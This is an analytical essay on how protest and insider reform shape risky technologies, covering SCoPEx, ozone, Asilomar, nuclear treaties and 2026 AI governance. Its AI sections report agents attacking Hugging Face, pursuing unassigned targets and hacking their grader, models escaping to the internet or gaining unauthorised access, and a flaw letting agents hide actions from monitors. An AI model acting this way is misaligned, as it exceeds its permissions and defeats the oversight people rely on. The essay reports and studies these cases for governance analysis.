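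Protest can also change decisions inside a company. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studies German pharmaceutical companies during the campaign against biotechnology. Opposition weakened the executives who championed the technology, divided senior managers and made investments look less certain. Some companies then shifted investment away from domestic biotechnology projects, though this is a limited victory for protesters if the work continues abroad. Companies that made decisions differently were less affected.

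### The balloon flight that Sweden cancelled

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to release a small amount of particles into the stratosphere and measure their behaviour. The results would have informed research on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. A balloon flight planned for June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, would have tested steering, power and communications without releasing particles.

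Opponents could appeal to two bodies able to stop the balloon flight. The first was an advisory committee that Harvard set up in 2019. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory running the experiment, had promised not to fly without the committee's recommendation. The second was the launch operator, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (7 March 2021), the company confirmed that it would need the committee's approval and would then make its own decision on legal and ethical grounds.

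The Saami Council represents organisations of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. According to Oksanen's *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Council learned of the project only in February 2021, when the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group alerted it. Both groups campaign against geoengineering. Environmental organisations had already objected in a letter dated 8 February, which Geoengineering Monitor (2021) published.

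The Saami Council then wrote to the advisory committee jointly with Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation. In *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they warned of catastrophic side effects and of a distraction from cutting emissions. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami and that almost everyone on the committee was from the United States. They also rejected the distinction between testing the balloon and releasing particles, arguing that the test was preparation for the release.

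The letter is dated 24 February 2021, though *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) gives 21 February and Harrison gives February 2022, months after the planned flight. On 31 March 2021, five weeks after the letter, the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it would not conduct the flight. The company had made its own decision in agreement with Harvard, although Harrison credits the committee with stopping the flight. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the committee, meanwhile, recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there and expected this to delay the launch until 2022.

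David Keith, one of the project's leaders, told Kahn and Levien that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to meet the Council. The Council's vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, accepted that the first test carried limited risks. She refused the meeting because it would have looked like a negotiation in which a few adjustments could make the test acceptable. Oksanen explains that Indigenous peoples have learned to object before developers can point to money already spent.

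The project gave way easily for reasons that apply to few companies. Its leaders wanted SCoPEx to be a model of well-governed research, so overruling their own committee would have defeated part of the purpose. They had no customers or product to protect. They also had few other ways to launch, since an American balloon operator had already cancelled and no other operator could offer a suitable flight that summer. Keith told Goering (2021, *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech*) that the test could move to the United States, but the team would still have needed the committee's approval there.

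SCoPEx, Harvard's geoengineering experiment, never flew. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment on 18 March 2024, as Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx*. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, blames the lack of field tests on opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Scientific American quotes the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, giving a different reason for stopping, that it was time to pursue other research.

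Harrison estimates that the campaign raised the probability of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. The timing supports a large effect, but the committee might have asked for a delay anyway. It was still reviewing the flight when the letter arrived and had already drafted a process for public engagement. Harrison estimates an effect of only 10 to 30 points for SPICE, an earlier geoengineering test. Its organisers postponed the test in September 2011, hours before campaigners published an open letter. The organisers already expected opposition, but they also had a conflict of interest over a patent, which is another possible reason for the postponement.

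The decision applied only to SCoPEx. Harvard continued other solar geoengineering research, and in 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released particles from balloons in Mexico.

### Seven conditions and how to test them

These cases suggest seven conditions that should make a campaign more likely to succeed. Each condition is useful only if evidence could count against it.

| Condition | What would count against it |
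|---|---|
| A veto point within reach | Campaigns with access to one stop no more projects than similar campaigns without it |
| Allies in office | Governments concede just as often when no official or party gains |
| A trigger event | Established campaigns do no better after an accident than before it |
| Prior public concern | Policy changes just as often where few people were worried beforehand |
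| A broad coalition | Single groups with similar resources win as often as alliances |
| A target that depends on what campaigners can withhold | Targets give way just as often when refusing would cost them nothing |
| Little scope to move elsewhere | Developers with other sites available abandon as many blocked projects as those without |

SCoPEx is evidence that some of these conditions are unnecessary. No accident preceded the campaign, and the Saami Council had been unaware of solar geoengineering until that February. The Council wrote to three Swedish ministries, according to its *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, but the company and the committee made the decisions. Trigger events, public concern and political allies probably matter more when campaigners oppose a national programme than when they oppose one flight by researchers who have agreed to ask permission.

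Public concern is especially hard to test as a condition for success because it can also result from success. Koopmans and Duyvendak found that anti-nuclear movements had more influence on public opinion where they had blocked or slowed nuclear construction. A poll taken after a victory would therefore exaggerate how much support the campaign had at the start.

Oksanen notes that the Saami and environmental groups united against SCoPEx, a proposed solar geoengineering experiment, despite having clashed over wind farms and the protection of wolves. It is easier to agree to reject a project than to agree on the rules for one, so a coalition that can stop a data centre may split when legislators ask what it wants instead.

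Researchers should record all seven conditions before they know the result. Otherwise they can always find conditions that fit it, such as an ally in office after a victory or the lack of one after a defeat. Even then they will struggle to separate the conditions' effects, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. It is more promising to compare cases that differ mainly in one condition, such as similar data-centre proposals in counties with and without a local vote.

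### Competition between companies and states

Campaigners have influenced policy on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, despite the strategic value of both. People who object to restraining AI usually argue that a company or country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies spread by default. Harrison replies that a technology that eventually spreads can still be open to restraint for years.

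AI has powerful backers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a network of technology companies, investors and government agencies that the US administration regards as critical to military dominance, while China commits vast state resources to AI research. He also criticises several forecasts of AI's future for leaving out organised opposition. Competition affects each of the seven conditions differently and strengthens some of them.

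Competition for investment makes officials more reluctant to veto a single company or site, because the investment may go to a neighbouring county or country. This risk is smaller for a regulator whose decision covers every company selling in a large market.

Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to refuse campaigners' demands, but politicians still compete with each other for votes. Governments also treated nuclear power as a national interest, yet opposition parties tended to be more critical of it than governing parties. Evidence that parties stop competing over AI whenever national security comes up would weaken the case for seeking allies in office.

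Trigger events can increase or reduce pressure for limits on AI. An accident at one developer might lead voters to demand limits on all of them, or it might only send customers to a rival with a better safety record. A foreign breakthrough could push officials towards fewer limits. People can also fear both advanced AI and the prospect of another country building it first. Polls that measure only the first fear will overstate support for a pause. The second fear can also split a coalition if some members want limits on every developer and others want them only on foreign ones.

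Competition between companies often increases campaigners' leverage over a single developer, because skilled staff and customers can leave for a rival. But when customers switch, a boycott may cost one company revenue without reducing the industry's total output. Business customers are also harder to recruit than supermarkets were. A supermarket could replace a genetically modified ingredient and keep selling food, but a company that believes AI makes it more productive will hesitate to give it up while its competitors keep using it.

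The objection is strongest when a project can move elsewhere, as data-centre developers can take a blocked project to another site. The SCoPEx team could not avoid its committee's oversight by changing countries, because the committee's authority covered the experiment wherever it took place. To tell whether competition has cancelled out the effect of blocking an AI project, researchers would need to track the developer's total computing capacity afterwards. Growth at the planned rate would mean that the campaign had only moved the project. The campaign has constrained the industry if the developer's capacity grows more slowly than planned and rivals do not make up the difference.

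## How experts, executives and officials change rules from inside

Elite-led reform usually goes through five steps. Experts agree on what the problem is, and some of them get access to officials or executives who can act on it. Someone drafts a standard, and governments or companies adopt it. Finally, an outside body enforces it. Reformers often stop before the last step, because companies agree more readily to a standard that nobody can enforce.

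The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of the early steps, which centers on epistemic communities. His *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject describes these as networks of experts whose advice officials rely on and who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what outcome they want, so experts who agree can shape the goal as well as the means. When experts disagree, officials can pick the ones who support what they already prefer.

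### The ozone layer

Haas applied the idea to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer.

Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays before governments acted, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, within months petitioned a federal agency for a ban. According to *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a teaching page from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the aerosol producer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop production as little as a year after the warning. Oregon then banned CFC sprays, and the federal government had done the same by October 1978. But aerosols were easier to replace than other uses of CFCs, because people could switch to a pump spray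 or a roll-on. Manufacturers found new uses for CFCs, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the bans.

Experts had more influence on what came next. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers who gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Haas concludes that the community affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. Its members persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and NASA scientists alongside Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the US side in the treaty talks. Because some of its members held office, the community had little need to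 seek access to government.

Governments signed a framework agreement in Vienna in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The Protocol set binding cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave governments a reason to join. It has lasted, and according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a research programme at Duke University, governments added another gas in 1999, sped up the phase-out of some CFC substitutes in 2007 and extended the treaty to a further group in 2016.

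*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives more weight to the chemical industry. Ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, so what governments could achieve depended heavily on the companies able to develop substitutes. Falkner accepts that regulation pushed companies to innovate, but thinks this is only a partial explanation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, refused for years to admit there was a problem and did not support international limits until 1986. Without substitutes in prospect, the same experts might have won only a weaker or later treaty.

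Reformers in AI lack this advantage. A chemical company could obey the treaty and sell the substitute, but a frontier developer that trains its models more slowly has no substitute to sell. It therefore has less reason to welcome a binding limit unless the limit also holds back its rivals.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge city council

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied.

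About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the safety measures matched the risk. A riskier experiment would need a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines.

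The scientists had gone from identifying the problem to official guidelines in about two years, and the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants. But the guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Nobody at Asilomar represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

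Some of those people lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Several Harvard scientists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their objections. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research. The council later extended the moratorium. It also appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these conditions into a city law the following month.

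The residents settled on a standard close to the scientists' own, and their main contribution was making it law throughout the city. They also showed that lay people could learn enough about the subject to regulate it, given time and experts who disagreed in front of them. The case combines civic pressure with reform from inside, because the council might never have acted without the dissenting scientists. The delay of about seven months did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But the law applied only in Cambridge, and Harvard could in principle have built elsewhere.

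### The pause letter and the government response

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause.

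No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Berg's group had asked fellow researchers to stop experiments that its members also wanted to do, in a field with little commercial competition. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no training runs of their own to stop. They were asking rival companies to give up revenue and had no grants to withhold from companies that refused.

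Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the proposal was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But legislators could also have used the time to write laws and set up regulators, work that depends much less on how capable the models are. Amodei himself says in the essay that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing.

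Governments did respond to the wider alarm about AI. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and issued an executive order that October. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The letter may have helped by showing officials that prominent experts were worried. But officials had already seen ChatGPT spread quickly, so they would probably have done much of this without the letter.

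Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, sometimes before release. Developers decide whether to give them access, and neither institute can block a model. But the institutes produce information that companies might not publish. In late July 2026, for example, Britain's institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, across 10 of 122 test runs, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' reporting.

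The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but politicians became less interested in safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts stressed economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Both countries have since removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

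Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. It required companies to share safety test results with the government but relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026, however, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as seemingly a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. Officials were still acting on the experts' diagnosis after Biden's order was gone, but companies could decline to take part.

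### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and named the safeguards that a model needed once it crossed one. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI adopted a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google followed in 2024.

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. It didn't need anyone's permission, and any rival developer, customer or official who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

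These frameworks can still change what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework gave staff an agreed threshold and a reason to act at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra involving software tools and kept a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

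Putting such frameworks into law does not automatically make them binding. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a developer may submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". If so, such a statute would enforce only the promises the company chose to put in the legal version.

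### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

By September 2026 Amodei had come to support slowing down, though not stopping. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI systems had become much better at helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

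Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Some of the coordination was "legally challenging", presumably in part because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so it would need government support.

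Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match the evaluator pledge. Musk replied "Dario is right", which committed him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Altman also said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, OpenAI might have taken a similar step without the essay.

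On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The single page commits each company to four layers of control:

- Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
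- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- An independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems

The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient auditor and having it run an easy test. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

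Amodei's essay probably had some influence on the Accord, since he published it 17 days earlier and also called for outside evaluators. But several companies already used evaluators, and the White House had its own reasons to act after a summer of incidents. The signatories may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, as calls for regulation were growing at the time, according to Crowell & Moring.

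### What became of the evaluator pledges

Evaluators and researchers tried to define the pledges before companies could interpret them for themselves. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. Its conditions would bar a developer from owning or governing its evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making any payment depend on its findings. Apollo Research, which does this work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

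Anthropic acted first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

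METR was the only one of Anthropic's evaluators with the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Whether that arrangement meets the open letter's conditions depends on how much other business the two companies do together.

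OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord sets a lower standard, so a company that made both promises can meet the easier one and claim to have kept its word.

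### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies also stopped or delayed some of their own work in 2026. The table lists the main cases and the companies' stated reasons. Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model receives rewards for good results.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
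|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
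| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | To get better at detecting misuse first |

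Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses well. Each pause followed a specific failure or warning, and the company stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, though it also cited rapid progress in its internal research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. Help Net Security reports that the changes significantly delayed frontier research and increased the computing power needed to run the models under monitoring by an estimated 20%. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept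 these drawbacks if it had only wanted to look responsible.

Outside pressure still mattered, though perhaps more for what OpenAI disclosed than for its decision to pause. The victim of the July attack could speak publicly about it, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position would find it hard to carry on as before, even if its managers wanted to. To separate the effects of outside pressure from internal causes, researchers would need to know how OpenAI treated similar failures that nobody outside the company had noticed.

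Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered it, according to Freedom Bunker. The company's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October and described it as a way to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Five weeks later Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier and added alignment to security as a reason. Both reasons may be true, but the change of emphasis suits a company that wanted credit for restraint. One critic said Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the failure as a virtue.

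Anthropic was under a lot of pressure. According to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control"), several researchers had warned of catastrophic damage, and Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. Employees of AI companies had also signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic disclosed the original delay before the vote on 3 November, so the election cannot have caused it, although executives may have expected the result. The election better explains the essay that Amodei published on 30 November, with a set of proposals for Congress.

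A comparison with Google somewhat supports the incident explanation. Politicians and campaigners were pressing the whole industry, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If general pressure were enough, Google should have slowed too. But OpenAI and Anthropic may be more exposed to that pressure, because more of their staff joined out of concern for safety. According to its prospectus, Anthropic had also had failures of its own, in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

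Incidents most likely caused OpenAI's pauses, while Anthropic most likely acted out of a mixture of genuine worry, concern for its reputation and political calculation. Confidence in this account of Anthropic's motives should be low while the evidence comes from the company itself. METR's team could provide better evidence by checking whether the new model had been ready to train in November.

None of these steps was a halt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more frontier models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," one of its product managers told CNBC. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on news of the delay.

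### Speed, competence and reach

The best argument for working from inside is speed. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Only 33 days passed between his September essay and the announcement that METR's team had started work at Anthropic. The ozone experts took 13 years to get from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol. But that treaty is binding, while METR works at Anthropic only as long as the company lets it.

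Insiders and the evaluators they admit also find problems that a legislature would not know how to look for. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Evaluators still depend on the company's word if they cannot insist on checking its repairs.

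One agreement can also cover many companies. The White House Accord applies to most of the leading American developers and to Nvidia, whose chips they use. A city council could not have achieved that. But no Chinese company signed, and Chinese developers publish models that come close to the American ones. Freedom Bunker puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

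### Promises that the promiser can withdraw

Executives and presidents can introduce rules quickly, but they or their successors can also remove them quickly. Trump cancelled Biden's order and Anthropic deleted its pause pledge, and nobody else could veto either decision. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, therefore objects to the question Amodei's essay leaves open. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and asks why the industry should police itself at all.

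In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

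Under its voluntary speed limit, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help with research on future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Competition, rather than hypocrisy, may explain the gap. He puts the leading American laboratories only a few months apart, so a developer that waited three months alone could lose its lead. Still, the gap suggests that voluntary limits will stay well below what the companies' own leaders think is safe.

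Amodei's proposals drew objections from opposite directions. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had worried about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Representative Greg Casar thought slowing down was not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

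Until Congress acts, a company can make its promises more durable by giving itself more to lose if it breaks them. For example, Anthropic can end METR's right to publish whenever it likes, but METR could then tell the public, and customers, employees and legislators could draw their own conclusions. No one inside the company had a comparable role in protecting the pause pledge when Anthropic removed it.

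## Nuclear and autonomous weapons: protesters, scientists and treaties

Treaties are usually harder to abandon than company policies, because a government has to leave a treaty openly, and its rivals may then leave too. During the Cold War, protesters and scientists both pressed for treaties on nuclear weapons, sometimes through the same organisations, and historians still disagree about how much either group achieved. Since 2013, campaigners have sought a treaty on weapons that select their own targets. Most governments say they want one, but Russia and the United States have not agreed to anything binding.

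### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with more than twice the force its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. By the following summer about 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

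Scientists gave opponents of nuclear testing evidence that fallout reached people far from the test sites. The explosions spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in growing bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. From 1958, researchers and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, collected about 300,000 milk teeth and found more strontium-90 in the teeth of children born as testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling got more than 9,000 scientists to sign a petition against testing. On 1 November 1961, an estimated 50,000 American women joined a one-day protest that gave rise to the group Women Strike for Peace.

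The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. Experts from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and agreed that distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere. A small underground explosion was harder to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government would accept only a few. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal.

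The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, gives protesters much of the credit for the nuclear test ban. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, likewise said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling had done more than arms controllers inside the government to move Kennedy towards a ban. Protest explains the timing less well. The two superpowers had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and both hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The protests probably made leaders want to stop fallout, while the crisis made them readier to reach an agreement.

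Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and one of SANE's founders, also carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped the White House build public support for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Soviet citizens could not campaign in this way, but some Soviet scientists could reach their leaders. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows their contacts with Western colleagues, many made at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Evangelista argues that a centralised state is hard for outsiders to reach but can change course quickly once its leader is convinced. Scientists in the United States got a hearing more easily but had more difficulty turning their advice into policy. This matches what Kitschelt found about nuclear power.

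Emanuel Adler, writing in the same 1992 journal issue as Haas, describes an epistemic community of American strategists and scientists who developed a theory of arms control around 1960. They believed that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely without disarming. Several of them advised Kennedy's administration, and their ideas spread to Soviet officials and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

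The test ban served these experts better than it served the protesters, many of whom wanted to end the arms race. The United States moved its testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and the movement shrank once fallout was no longer a daily worry. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the treaty has lasted, and none of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since signing it.

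### The freeze movement and Ronald Reagan

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and voters in nine states approved it. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. That was roughly 0.4% of the US population, far below the 3.5% threshold that later activists adopted.

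The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Supporters had accepted an amendment under which the freeze could lapse if arms reductions did not follow, and the Senate did not pass the resolution. Because it was not binding, House members could please freeze supporters without giving up any weapons, and later that month they released money for the MX, a new nuclear missile.

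The larger dispute is over whether the movement changed President Reagan. Harrison describes a dramatic shift in which Reagan stopped suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters and told them "I'm with you". But Reagan said those words in April 1982, before he accused foreign agents that autumn of helping to stir up the movement. In 1983, though, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

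Wittner argues that protest in Europe and the United States pushed Reagan into negotiations his administration had not wanted. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) describes three ways this can happen. Protesters can make a president worry about the next election, give members of Congress a reason to withhold money for weapons, or strengthen officials who already favour talks. In 1983 some moderates in Congress voted for the MX missile in exchange for a more flexible US position in arms talks.

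Other historians attribute the change in policy to Reagan himself. Paul Lettow (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze movement existed. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change to the months around January 1984. In her account, Reagan feared that the two sides were close to war, especially after Soviet officials appeared to take a NATO exercise in November 1983 as possible cover for an attack. If either is right, protest did not give Reagan his aim, though it may have made it easier for him to overrule hawkish advisers.

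Changes in the Soviet Union best explain the treaties that followed. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. By then the freeze movement had faded, and Reagan had won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze. American voters therefore seem unlikely to have forced the treaty on him.

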